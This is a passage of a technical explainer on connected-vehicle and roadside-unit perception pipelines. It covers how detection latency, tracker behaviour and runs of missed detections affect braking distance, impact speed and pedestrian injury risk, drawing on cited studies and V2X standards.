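# Safety risks of compromised perception in roadside units and connected vehicles: missed pedestrians, red-light runners and delayed braking

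## How roadside and vehicle cameras produce warnings and braking

Many new cars have a forward-facing camera and software that uses its images to warn the driver or apply the brakes. Some intersections have pole-mounted cameras that serve a similar purpose, with a nearby computer to process the video. If the intersection also has a roadside unit (RSU), a device that exchanges radio messages with vehicles, it can send the results to connected vehicles, which send and receive safety messages by radio whether or not they drive themselves. Engineers call the steps that turn camera images into a list of road users a perception pipeline. Drivers and braking systems act on that list, so people can get hurt when it is wrong or out of date. Errors and delays can come from a broken part, a weakness in the software, or deliberate interference, which is called compromise.

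Three functions depend on the list. Pedestrian warning alerts the driver, and pedestrian braking stops the car, when someone on foot is in the car's path or about to enter it. Red-light warning alerts a driver who is about to cross the stop line on red, or warns other drivers about that driver. Braking for a vehicle ahead slows the car when the gap in front closes too fast.

### In the car

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb between two parked vans as a car approaches. The car's camera captures a frame, commonly every 33 milliseconds (ms). A neural network called an object detector processes the frame and outputs boxes, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence score. Detectors often produce several overlapping boxes for the same woman. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and discards others that overlap it heavily. Its workload grows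 with the number of boxes, which is one reason that many boxes can slow a pipeline down. Some newer detectors do without this step.

The software also drops boxes whose score falls below a threshold. If the threshold is high, the software misses the woman while a van still half covers her, and if it is low, the software reports people who are not there. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (Turkcan, 2026) describes a prototype for intersections that sets the threshold as low as 0.1 to raise recall, the share of objects present that the detector reports, and leaves the filtering to later stages.

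The tracker then links the woman's box in this frame to her boxes in earlier frames, which gives her speed and direction. A common method moves each existing track forward at constant velocity, then matches the new boxes to the predicted positions. Wei, Zhang and Wu (2025) describe a roadside system they built for California's transport department in *Vulnerable Road User (VRU)*. Its tracker confirms a new track only after consistent detections and deletes a track that has not been updated for a set time. Waiting for confirmation delays when the system first counts the woman as present. Keeping tracks without updates preserves hers through a few missed frames, but it also keeps people on the list after they have gone. Turkcan's tracker holds a lost track for up to ten seconds and needs four frames, or 133 ms, before it has a usable speed.

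The last software stage projects the woman's and the car's paths ahead and calculates the time to collision (TTC), which is how long they would take to meet if neither changed course or speed. In the simplest case, this is the distance between them divided by the speed at which it shrinks. Wei and colleagues flag a conflict when TTC stays below a threshold, for example 1.5 seconds, over several frames. A car's emergency braking typically works on the same principle, giving a warning first and applying the brakes at a shorter TTC. The brakes then need time to build up pressure.

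Braking for a vehicle ahead goes through the same stages, but the target is easier because a car is large and has usually been in view for a while. Many cars also use radar, which measures distance and closing speed directly. For red lights, the software instead has to work out which signal governs the car's lane and what colour it shows, or receive that information by radio.

### At the intersection

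A roadside camera may have a pedestrian in view while vans still hide her from the driver. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Basic Set of Applications* (2024), a catalogue from the European telecommunications standards body, includes cooperative emergency braking and roadside perception of vulnerable road users who carry no radio device. Vulnerable road users are pedestrians, cyclists and others without a vehicle around them.

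The video goes to an edge computer, which sits in a cabinet or on the pole. Anowar (2026) argues in *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* for keeping the computation there, because sending data to a distant data centre and back would use up the time available to act. The processing stages are the same as in the car, with an extra one when several cameras cover the same ground. Wei and colleagues convert every camera's detections into shared ground coordinates and merge any that lie within 0.4 metres of each other. Accurate calibration is therefore important, because if a camera shifts on its mount, the system can register one person as two.

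The RSU then broadcasts the result. In the design by Wei and colleagues, a driver gets a dashboard map with an instruction such as "Stop" or "Slow Down", plus a sound or vibration. An automated car can pass the woman's position straight to its planner, the software that chooses its path and speed. In *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the roadside computer takes over a connected automated car when it enters the RSU's area by sending it control signals, and the car resumes its own control once it has passed through. This system uses LiDAR (laser scanning) instead of cameras, and in trials on a Tokyo campus the decision step took about 42 ms. In this design, an error in roadside perception can reach a car's controls without a driver judging it first.

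Turkcan's prototype shows the sources of delay in a current camera system most clearly. It has one fisheye camera with a 200-degree view, mounted 3.66 metres up a pole, and one small computer. It warns pedestrians and cyclists of each other with a coloured light and a bell, and has no radio link to vehicles. The neural network takes 21.3 ms per frame and all processing together takes 30.1 ms, slightly less than the time between frames. Reading out the sensor, moving the image over a USB cable and buffering it take longer, at 50 to 100 ms, and queuing, decoding or an overheating computer can push that to 200 ms. Cameras that send compressed video over a network add further delay that is hard to predict. On test images with simulated fisheye distortion, recall for people was 0.755, so about a quarter of the people in single images had no matching detection box and the tracker has to fill in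 their positions.

The system by Wei and colleagues runs the whole process, from two cameras and two LiDARs to the radio warning, ten times a second with less than 100 ms of processing. It has run on recorded data and a movable rig, and its builders planned a first installation at an intersection in Riverside, California. The survey *Vulnerable Road User Detection for Roadside-Assisted Safety Protection* (2025) lists existing commercial equipment, including Commsignia units that combine cameras, LiDAR and radar, and an Ouster LiDAR traffic-management system in Chattanooga.

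### The messages

Standards bodies have fixed the format of these broadcasts so that any maker's equipment can read them. American and European names differ.

| Message | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Safety Message (BSM); in Europe, Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM) | Vehicle | Its own position, speed and heading |
| Personal Safety Message (PSM) | A pedestrian's device, or the RSU on the pedestrian's behalf | Position and movement of a person |
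| Sensor Data Sharing Message (SDSM); in Europe, Collective Perception Message (CPM) | RSU or vehicle | Objects its sensors have detected: type, position, velocity, size |
| Signal Phase and Timing (SPaT), with MAP | RSU | The state of the lights, and the layout of the lanes they govern |
| Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM), European | RSU or vehicle | A particular hazard or event |

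The woman between the vans would appear in a Sensor Data Sharing Message (SDSM) or a Personal Safety Message (PSM). The red-light warning for the driver approaching the signal relies on signal phase and timing (SPaT) and intersection map (MAP) messages, whose data can come from the signal controller without a camera.

Periodic messages such as SPaT go out continuously, so a receiver can notice when they stop. Gaps between event messages are harder to interpret. *Edge-AI Perception Node for Cooperative Road-Safety Enforcement and Connected-Vehicle Integration* (Charran and Dubey, 2026) describes a roadside camera that detects cars running red lights and publishes CAM- or DENM-type alerts, at most ten a second, suppressing repeats of the same event for a few seconds. Such a device has nothing to send most of the time, so a quiet channel may mean either that nobody is running the light or that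 the camera has failed.

An explicit all-clear would remove that ambiguity. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Communications Project Task 3 Final Report* (2005), which seven carmakers prepared with the US transport department, proposed a roadside signal to tell vehicles merging from a side road with poor visibility that no traffic was coming. The drawback is the risk of a false all-clear, a message or system state indicating that the way is free when it is not.

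### The 100 ms limit

Papers on connected vehicles routinely give 100 ms as the maximum latency for safety messages. The survey *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025), for instance, lists 100 ms and ten messages a second for intersection collision warning, lane-change assistance and emergency-vehicle warning alike. (V2X, "vehicle-to-everything", is the umbrella term for these radio links.)

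The 100-millisecond figure goes back at least to NHTSA's 2005 report, which lists "~100 msec" and about ten messages a second for traffic-signal violation warnings, alerts about pedestrians on a crossing, and intersection collision warnings. NHTSA called these requirements preliminary. It defined the delay as the time between when information is available to be transmitted and when it is received. For warnings of an approaching emergency vehicle, it allowed one second, ten times what the 2025 survey gives.

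The cellular standard has the same scope. *Service requirements for V2X services* (2022), from the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP, requires networks to carry messages between two vehicles, or between a vehicle and an RSU, within 100 ms. The limit is 20 ms for pre-crash sensing and 1,000 ms for messages that travel through the operator's network to a server. These limits cover the time from when the sending application generates a data packet to when the receiving application has it. The requirement is still current. The ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, lists an approved version from October 2025 and relies on it for latency in a draft on vulnerable road users.

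So the limit covers only the radio link, not the image capture and processing before it or the driver's reaction and braking after it. If Turkcan's normal camera and processing times, 80 to 130 ms together, are followed by a radio link that just meets the standard, the woman's position is 180 to 230 ms old when it arrives. If the RSU sends ten messages a second, her position may also wait up to 100 ms for the next one. These delays can occur even when every component is within its specification.

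Sources also use 100 ms for different intervals, so two suppliers can both quote that figure and deliver data of quite different ages. *Real-world Latency Analysis of Vehicular Visible Light Communication with Multiple LED Transmitters* (2026) cites a European rule for cooperative perception, the sharing of sensor detections among vehicles and RSUs. The rule allows 100 ms between generating data and transmitting it, which excludes the time the message takes to arrive. The "less than 100 ms" reported by Wei and colleagues refers to processing.

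Measurements suggest that the radio is seldom the bottleneck for short messages. In road tests for *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a CPM from a moving car took 4.10 ms on average to reach a stationary receiver, while the whole perception system updated only about five times a second. Large messages can take much longer. Some cooperative-perception methods send intermediate neural-network data instead of a finished object list. In *Fresh, Not Full* (2026), one such message of 0.106 megabytes, about 350 times the size of the largest periodic message covered by the 3GPP requirement, took 893 ms over a real cellular V2X link. As a result, average precision, a standard score for detection accuracy, fell from about 70 to 54.

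### Bad output and its causes

A pipeline can fail in four ways. Its list of detected objects can be wrong, placing the woman in the other lane or labelling her as something else. The list can arrive normally but omit her, which engineers call a missed detection or false negative. It can arrive so late that its data are stale, meaning too old to act on safely. Or the pipeline can deliver no list at all.

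Any of these failures can result from a fault, a model limitation or a compromise. A fault is a breakdown of hardware or software. A model limitation is a case that working equipment does not handle well enough. A compromise is a failure that someone causes intentionally.

| Output | Fault | Limit of the model | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | A knocked camera puts a pedestrian in the wrong place | The detector labels an e-scooter rider as a pedestrian, so the predicted speed is too low | A forged message reports a car that does not exist |
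| Missing | Dirt covers part of the lens | The person is small, dark or half hidden | An object-removal attack deletes the person from the video feed |
| Late | An overheating computer slows down | A crowded scene takes longer to process | A latency attack makes the computation take much longer |
| Silent | A camera or radio loses power | The software suspends output in heavy fog | Jamming blocks the radio channel |

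Receivers can recognise some of these more easily than others. A gap in a periodic message is obvious, and a receiver can detect lateness if each message carries an accurate capture time. Charran and Dubey synchronise their clocks to within 10 ms for their time stamps. But a receiver cannot tell from the message itself that a pedestrian is missing. Under Turkcan's decision logic, the device shows a green light and plays a chime when a pedestrian is present and no cyclist has been detected in the previous 58 frames, about two seconds. If the detector misses an approaching cyclist, the pedestrian gets a false all-clear even though every component is in working order.

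The cause of a bad output mainly affects how often it occurs and when. A cable can break regardless of who is on the crossing. The model's limitations cluster in conditions such as night or rain, and an attacker can wait for the worst moment. Turkcan's list of remaining risks combines "sensor tamper / failure" in a single entry, which the tests did not cover and which rules out unsupervised use for now. Tampering and failure may have the same effect on the person on the crossing, but anyone estimating their likelihood has to consider them separately.

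### Two kinds of red-light runner

The phrase "red-light runner" covers two situations. In one, the stale-perception runner, the car that depends on the pipeline runs the light itself because its software still treats the signal as green or a SPaT message is out of date. A yellow phase of several seconds separates green from red, so a delay of a few frames will rarely take a car across the line well into the red; the output has to be seconds old or wrong.

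In the other situation, the unreported runner, a different car runs the light, perhaps an old one with almost no electronics, and the roadside system fails to report it to the people in its way. The 2005 carmakers' report covered the two situations with separate applications. Traffic-signal violation warning is for the driver about to run the light, while intersection collision warning is for everyone else and needs the position, speed, acceleration and turning status of approaching vehicles.

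Charran and Dubey's camera derives a virtual stop line from the edge of the crosswalk and registers a violation when a tracked vehicle crosses that line during red. This is sufficient for issuing a fine, but a warning triggered this way would start only when the car is already entering the crosswalk. To protect a pedestrian there, a system has to predict the violation from the car's approach.

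## How delay becomes distance and impact speed

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres every second, so each 100 ms between a pedestrian coming into view and the brakes taking hold adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance. Once the car has used up its spare distance, any further delay raises the speed at which it hits the pedestrian.

### Where the time goes

Suppose the woman between the vans steps out in front of a car that brakes by itself. If she does so just after the camera captures a frame, the software cannot detect her until the next one, up to 33 ms later at 30 frames per second. In Turkcan's roadside device, capturing and processing the image then take 80 to 130 ms, and the tracker needs another 133 ms to estimate a speed. Brakes also need time to build pressure, assumed here to be 150 ms. If the car's pipeline performs like Turkcan's, the total delay is 363 to 446 ms.

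Using information from a roadside unit can add as much as 200 ms of further delay, from the radio link and the wait for the next message. If the car warns the driver instead of braking, the driver's reaction adds about a second.

Slow computing causes harm in two ways, which *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi, 2023) distinguishes for a robot arm that works beside people. Response time is the part of the delay during which the machine keeps moving, so it shortens the distance left. Perception time, the time spent on each frame, determines how many frames the detector can process before that distance runs out. If 0.3 s remain, a pipeline that handles 30 frames a second can process nine frames, while one that needs 116 ms per frame can process two. A tracker that requires five detections in a row can therefore confirm a pedestrian only with the faster pipeline.

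### Stopping distance and impact speed

During the delay t the car travels v·t at its original speed v. It then brakes at a deceleration a and needs a further v²/2a to stop:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/2a

The second term follows from the rule for constant deceleration: braking over a distance x takes 2·a·x off the square of the speed. If the pedestrian is at a distance d that is shorter than the stopping distance, the same rule gives the speed at which the car hits her, provided it has begun to brake by then:

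impact speed = √(v² − 2a·(d − v·t))

Setting the stopping distance equal to d gives the longest delay with which the car can still stop:

tolerable delay = d/v − v/2a

A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² (hard braking on a dry road) needs 13.8 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead, the car covers the remaining 6.2 metres in 0.45 s, so the total delay from the camera to the brakes can be at most 0.45 s if the car is to stop in time.

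| Total delay | Distance before braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 4.2 m | Stops 2 m short |
| 0.45 s | 6.2 m | Stops at the pedestrian |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | Hits at about 11 km/h |
| 0.7 s | 9.7 m | Hits at about 25 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 13.9 m | Hits at about 37 km/h |
| 1.44 s or more | 20 m | Hits at 50 km/h, without having braked |

Impact speed grows with the square root of the time over budget, so the first few milliseconds over budget add the most speed. Going from 0.45 to 0.5 s turns a stop into an 11 km/h collision, whereas going from 0.95 to 1.0 s adds less than 2 km/h. Attacks can add delays of several seconds, far beyond the last row of the table.

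The budget also changes sharply with speed and road surface. With the same 20 metres and the same brakes, it is 1.8 s at 30 km/h and about 0.01 s at 60 km/h. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it is 0.05 s at 50 km/h. A fixed latency target such as 100 ms is therefore well within the budget in some encounters but exceeds it in others.

Late information can still be useful if it concerns someone the car cannot see yet. If a roadside camera detects the woman one second before she emerges from between the vans, the earlier sighting gives the car 13.9 metres more room to stop, and an extra 0.2 s of messaging delay reduces that by 2.8 metres.

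### From impact speed to injury

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted risk curves to 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck a pedestrian aged 16 or over. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, and Monfort and Mueller published the study in the *Journal of Safety Research* in September 2025. For a pedestrian and a vehicle that are average for the sample, the risk of death at an impact speed of s km/h is

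p = 1 / (1 + e^(3.280 − 0.123·(s − 42.79)))

In the 20-metre example, a 0.5 s delay leads to an impact at 11 km/h, with a risk of death below 0.1%. A 1.0 s delay leads to an impact at 37 km/h, with a risk of about 2%. If the car never brakes, the risk is between 8% and 10%, depending on whether it is taken from the study's printed formula or its list of speeds, which gives a 10% risk at 50.3 km/h.

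Deaths alone understate the harm at these speeds. The study's matching formula for serious injury or death gives a risk of about 4% at 11 km/h, 28% at 37 km/h and just over half at 50 km/h. Above 50 km/h, the risk of death rises quickly. In IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), the estimated risk of death is 1% at 20 mph (32 km/h), 19% at 35 mph (56 km/h) and over 80% at 50 mph (80 km/h).

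These averages cover vehicles and people with very different risks. As impact speed rises from 24 to 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury rises from 9% to 52% with a car of median height, and from 11% to 91% with a median pickup truck. The estimated risk also depends on age. The formula gives a 75-year-old a roughly 20% risk of death at 50 km/h, although the age effect on deaths fell just short of statistical significance. The study excluded children, whose height affects where a vehicle hits them.

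The curve also depends on the vehicles in the sample. The risk of death reaches 10% at 56 km/h in German data and at 39 km/h in American crashes from the 1990s. Crash databases overrepresent severe cases, so Monfort and Mueller weighted their sample to match national figures. Their curve is based on 202 crashes, which is enough to show roughly how large the risk is but not enough for fine comparisons.

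### Tolerable latency in traffic

The budget formula uses one gap and one speed, but a car in traffic is surrounded by many road users on different paths. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that repeatedly computes a tolerable latency for each of them as the car drives.

For each road user, the model uses a predicted path to test processing latencies from 1 s down in steps of 33 ms. It assumes that the car continues unchanged for its reaction time and then brakes hard. A latency passes if, at some later moment, the car has used no more than 90% of the available distance and is moving at no more than 90% of the other road user's speed. The longest latency that passes is the tolerable latency for that road user. A camera must meet the shortest tolerable latency among the road users in its view, and one divided by that latency is the lowest safe frame rate.

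The reaction time includes a penalty for confirmation. If l is the latency under test and l₀ the system's current latency, the model sets

reaction time = l + K·(l − l₀)

where K is the number of frames the software needs to confirm an object. Hsiao and colleagues use five, so every millisecond by which the pipeline slows down adds six milliseconds to the reaction time.

Tests of the model used NVIDIA's driving software to simulate nine scenarios on a three-lane road. In the most demanding one, the car is travelling at 40 mph (64 km/h) when a vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals a stationary obstacle. At the most critical moment, the front camera could tolerate a delay of 167 ms. The side cameras could tolerate 500 ms or more, because little was happening there. In another scenario, nobody was beside the car and the side cameras' limit was 1,000 ms.

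When another vehicle cut in far ahead, the car braked hardest at first, but its tolerable latency was shortest later, once the gap had closed. In all nine scenarios, the model's estimates of the required frame rates were higher than the lowest rate that avoided a collision. The estimated rates still meant processing at most 36% as many frames as running every camera at 30 frames per second.

The safety margins strongly affect how much latency is acceptable. In the 20-metre example, the model would allow the car only 18 metres to stop and, if the car is not already braking, assume a deceleration of 4.9 m/s². Stopping from 50 km/h would then take 19.7 metres, so even zero latency would be too much, although a car that actually brakes at 7 m/s² could stop within the full 20 metres after a delay of up to 0.45 s.

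More important for pedestrians, the model covers only road users the car has already detected. Hsiao and colleagues leave hidden and undetected ones to future work, so the model gives no tolerable latency for the woman between the vans until the system has found her. Safety standards set a related limit, the time allowed for handling a fault, a topic that belongs with the rating of hazards.

### Warning a human driver

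A warning has to arrive much earlier than a braking command. Malinverno, Avino and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance*, simulated a service that runs over the mobile network. Cars and pedestrians' phones report their positions ten times a second, and a server alerts those on a collision course. The time a driver has left to act is

T_A = T_FA − T_D − T_H

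T_FA is the time from the first alert to the collision. T_D is the time taken to send the alert and process it in the car, and the study allows 400 ms for the processing. T_H is the driver's reaction time, which the study sets at 1 s for a person and zero for an automated car. A warning counts as too late if T_A is shorter than the time the car needs to stop.

With the pedestrian 20 metres ahead, T_FA is 1.44 s, and processing and reaction use up 1.4 s of it, so the driver would hit her at 49 km/h. To stop in time, he or she would need the alert about 2.4 s ahead, when the car is 33 metres away.

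The study's own test is stricter because it compares T_A with the full stopping time, v/a, which is 2 s here. A braking car takes longer to reach the collision point than one that holds its speed, so it needs a margin of only half that, v/2a. Some of the warnings the study counts as late would therefore have been early enough.

Even so, most of the delay came from processing and reaction time. The service detected all collisions between vehicles, but on average it detected about 14% of them too late for a human driver. It detected none too late for automated cars. Moving the server further away made almost no difference, because it added only 15 ms to 400 ms of processing and one second of reaction time.

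Earlier warnings bring more false alerts. At 50 km/h, alerts that came 3 s or less before impact were useless, so the alert threshold had to be at least 4 s. Malinverno and colleagues set it at 10 s for vehicles and 5 s for pedestrians. With these settings, more than 60% of the alerts about other vehicles and around 80% of those about pedestrians were for collisions that would not have happened. In half of the false pedestrian alerts, the car and pedestrian passed within about 2 metres of each other, and a driver might not regard those alerts as false. Still, drivers who get many unnecessary warnings may start to ignore them.

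The server also accepts position messages up to 0.8 s old. A car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in that time, so the server can accept a message that is too old for the 20-metre case.

### Measured delays

In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues timed the perception software of two open driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, on a workstation with a powerful graphics card. Apollo took 8 ms on average to detect objects in a camera image and 116 ms in a LiDAR scan. It merges the two results only after LiDAR detection finishes, so the faster camera detector does not shorten the delay. Autoware, which used only LiDAR, took 128 ms.

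Apollo's LiDAR detector received 20 scans a second but could process only 8.6, and it dropped 52.7% of the scans. If each result takes 116 ms and the next computation starts only when the last one ends, the latest list of detected objects is 232 ms old by the time the next one arrives. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.2 metres in that time. Each additional object added about 0.8 ms of delay, so a crowded crossing takes longer to process than an empty road.

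In one simulated test by Pham and colleagues, Autoware drove 60 metres and changed lanes in 30 seconds. When they added four vehicles in the adjacent lane, the share of frames that took more than 100 ms rose from 13.8% to 23%, and the car stopped and never changed lanes. The delays caused more frames to be dropped, so the tracker at times went over a second without detecting a vehicle and deleted it. The vehicle then reappeared as a new object with no history, which led to poor predictions and constant replanning. In this test the car stopped, but the same gap in detection could affect a vehicle it needed to avoid.

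Sharing detections between vehicles adds steps that each take time. *Collective Perception* (2023) is one of the few studies to measure these delays on the road, and it reports them component by component for two street-legal automated cars. It evaluates uses of the technology by their time advantage, which is how much sooner a car learns of something than it would through its own sensors.

The survey *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that a 200 ms delay reduced average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, by 49% when vehicles shared raw sensor data and by 54% when they shared lists of detected objects. A method designed to cope with delay lost less than 4% for each extra 100 ms.

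Much of that loss probably comes from displacement. A car at 50 km/h moves 2.8 metres in 200 ms, so its delayed bounding box overlaps the car too little to count as a match. A receiver that knows the capture time and the car's speed can correct for this by moving the box forward. A pedestrian at walking pace moves only about 0.3 metres in that time, and the larger problem for her is how far the approaching car has travelled.

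When a person drives a car remotely, the delay is longer still. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports an average of about 500 ms for a prototype on commercial 4G and 5G networks, excluding the driver's reaction time. Up to 60% of that delay came between the driver's control input and the vehicle's physical response. A supplier who quotes only camera-to-screen time can therefore leave out more than half of the delay.

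*LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated how delayed decisions affect safety. The test was closed-loop, meaning the output controls the vehicle, so errors can end in a collision. The delay came from a software-simulated remote operator, not from a camera. The operator ordered the car to brake once the perceived probability of a collision passed 0.3.

In a right turn, the operator reached that threshold 0.29 s late with a delay of 100 ms and 0.75 s late with a delay of 200 ms. From 300 ms on, the operator noticed some risk but never reached the threshold before the crash. The lost time can thus be several times the delay, probably because a prediction from an older scene does not yet include the turn. Collision rates in the right turn rose from 81% at 200 ms to 97% at 400 ms. The study reports no rate for undelayed decisions in these deliberately dangerous scenarios, so the figures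 show a trend but not how many of the crashes the delay caused. When the operator's display accounted for the delay, the collision rate was 9% at 200 ms but still 73% at 400 ms.

### Why one study found no extra collisions

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *A Communication-Latency-Aware Co-Simulation Platform*. They simulated a car whose driver-assistance software runs on a remote server, using network delays from 5G measurements in Shanghai and at a Hungarian test track. The car drove on a motorway at 90 to 130 km/h, and in half of the conditions nearby vehicles braked suddenly or cut in.

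These provoked conflicts raised the collision rate about fivefold, but the rate was much the same with no network delay, the Chinese delays or the Hungarian delays. Delay also had no consistent effect on the number of cut-ins in which one road user reached a spot less than a second after another had left it (a post-encroachment time, or PET, under one second). The ride did get worse, as the energy of the car's acceleration at the frequencies passengers feel most rose by about 4% with the Chinese delays and 19% with the Hungarian ones.

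Motorway driving explains part of this. When one car follows another and the leader brakes no harder than the follower can, their braking distances roughly cancel, so the follower can tolerate a delay about as long as its time gap. The study classes a gap below 50 metres as critical, but at 130 km/h a 50-metre gap is still 1.4 s. If a pedestrian is standing in the road, the car's whole braking distance has to fit within the gap.

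The simulated car also had an ideal sensor that supplied the true positions and speeds of other vehicles, never missed anyone, and lost no time to image processing or confirmation. The network delay was therefore almost the only delay in the system. With fifteen starting configurations per condition, a small rise in collisions would have been hard to detect. Zhao and colleagues limit the finding to "non-extreme scenarios".

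Delay also makes the ride less comfortable, because a car that starts braking later has to brake harder to stop in the same place. In the 20-metre example, it needs 4.8 m/s² with no delay, 6.1 m/s² with a 0.3 s delay, and the full 7 m/s² with a 0.45 s delay. Up to that point, passengers feel the delay only as rougher braking. At full braking, a car delayed by 0.4 s stops 0.7 metres short of the pedestrian, but another 100 ms of network delay would make it hit her at 11 km/h.

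## When a missed detection is dangerous

A car can still brake safely for a pedestrian even if its detector misses her in one frame out of ten, because the tracker fills the gaps. The danger comes from consecutive misses. If they last longer than the tracker can bridge, it drops the pedestrian from the list of road users and the car stops braking for her.

### How a run of misses defeats the tracker

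Suppose the detector has found the woman between the vans and the car has begun to slow down. In the next frame, a van's mirror hides part of her and the detector outputs no box. The tracker moves her track forward by about 5 centimetres, and the car keeps braking. If the detector finds her again one frame later, the missed detection has not affected the car.

If the detector misses a pedestrian for a set number of consecutive frames, the tracker deletes her track, and the planner then treats the road as clear. When the detector finds her again, the tracker has to confirm her as a new person. If the tracker keeps a track through c missed frames and needs m frames to confirm a new one, a longer run of n misses leaves the planner with no track of her for about n − c + m frames.

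*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) measures how a gap in detection affects braking. In motorway tests, the vehicle ahead vanished from the perception output for more than 0.4 s, and the following car hit it in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the reappearing vehicle as newly detected and started braking 0.6 s late on average. The shortest time to collision fell from 1.9 s to 0.7 s. Collisions were rarer in stop-and-go traffic, but the car came within a metre of the vehicle ahead in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% when perception worked normally. The study is about attacks, but ordinary misses that leave the same gap cause the same problem.

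### The stopped car ahead

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how many missed detections it takes to cause a crash in one common situation. An automated car travelling at 40 km/h approaches a stationary car. Normally it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², and stops 4 metres behind the other car. Its LiDAR detector processes ten frames a second, and its tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses.

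Once the track is gone, the car treats the road as clear and may accelerate. This is most dangerous 19.65 metres from the stationary car, where the speed is down to about 29 km/h. If the car accelerates for 0.48 s from there, it reaches 34 km/h, and its hardest braking, 2.86 m/s², can no longer prevent a collision. At ten frames a second, 0.48 s is about five frames. Adding the nine earlier misses that the tracker bridges gives 14 missed frames, or 1.4 s.

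These numbers apply only to this vehicle, which has weak brakes. With the 7 m/s² braking of the earlier examples, the same calculation gives a tolerable interruption of about 0.9 s, or nine frames after the tracker drops the object. A tracker that drops objects after fewer missed frames would shorten the total.

Salay and colleagues then estimated how often their detector would miss the car 14 times in one approach. On a German dataset of daytime driving in clear weather, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. They raised these rates to 6.7% and 11% to allow for sampling error. The longest approach lasts 55 frames, and they counted any 14 misses within it as a crash, even if the misses were scattered. The resulting crash probability was about one in 10,000 per approach. They assumed that the car meets a stationary car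 every 500 metres, which gives one crash in about 5,000 km.

The figure of one crash in 5,000 km is meant as an upper limit, though an actual rate that high would be unacceptable. Nearly 90% of the figure comes from the crowded scenes. The measured miss rate there was no worse than elsewhere, but it was based on only 67 frames, so the margin of error was wide. More test data could lower the limit without any change to the detector.

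Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reused the case with a camera detector and assumed that every miss leads to a crash. With their miss rate of 23%, this implies a crash about every 2 km. The assumption is cautious, but it ignores the tracker, and the result is too pessimistic for judging a real car.

### Why average recall misleads

Recall is an average over many frames, so it does not show whether misses are scattered or come in runs. If a detector has 90% recall and its misses are independent from frame to frame, the probability that it misses a pedestrian in nine given consecutive frames is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. If each miss is instead followed by another miss 80% of the time, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8⁸, or about 1.7%.

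Both detectors have 90% recall. The second starts a run of misses less often (after 2.2% of successful detections), but its runs last five frames on average, compared with 1.1 for the first. If a road user stayed in view continuously at ten frames a second, a run of nine or more misses would start about every three and a half years with the first detector and about every 30 seconds with the second.

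Several published models nevertheless assume independent frames. Zhang and colleagues calculate the probability that a robot arm hits a person as (1 − recall)^m, where m is the number of frames the software can process before it is too late to stop. The one-in-10,000 figure for the stopped car also assumes independence. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual-looking cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector never recognised one stationary car in 1,000, crashes with those cars alone would be ten times as frequent as the calculated limit allows, while average recall would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points.

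Missed detections are likely to come in runs. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a typical trained network always gives the same output for the same image and has no memory of earlier ones. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so a network that fails on one frame is likely to fail on the next. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) similarly argues that the chance of detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, such as distance or a black surface that absorbs laser light. The tracker it proposes therefore estimates how detectable each object is and carries that estimate from frame to frame.

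*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates driving with missed detections that are correlated over time. A simulated car approaches another vehicle and follows it to a red light, while the software randomly removes that vehicle from the car's perception. The testers separately set the share of time the vehicle is missing and the average length of the gaps, up to 10 s. Recall reflects only the share of time missing.

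These arguments support correlation but do not establish how strong it is in a particular detector. The 80% above is an illustration. A real value has to be measured on continuous video of the same road users, because a test set of unconnected images contains no runs of consecutive frames.

Turkcan's device gives a pedestrian the all-clear after 58 frames without a detected cyclist. If misses were independent, 58 in a row would almost never happen, even at the device's recall of 0.755 for people. But if the detector could not recognise a particular cyclist at all, it would miss them in all 58 frames and the device would still give the all-clear.

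### Missed frames as delay

If the detector misses a pedestrian in the first n frames in which she is visible, the car reacts n frame intervals late. A missed detection therefore has the same effect as a slow computer, and the stopping-distance formula covers both. With a frame rate f and a normal delay t₀ from camera to brakes, the longest run of misses that still lets the car stop is

n = f · (d/v − v/2a − t₀)

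The table applies this to a car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s². The pedestrian comes into view 25 metres ahead, the camera takes 30 frames a second, and the normal delay is 0.4 s.

| Missed frames | Total delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 s | Stops 5.7 m short |
| 6 | 0.6 s | Stops 2.9 m short |
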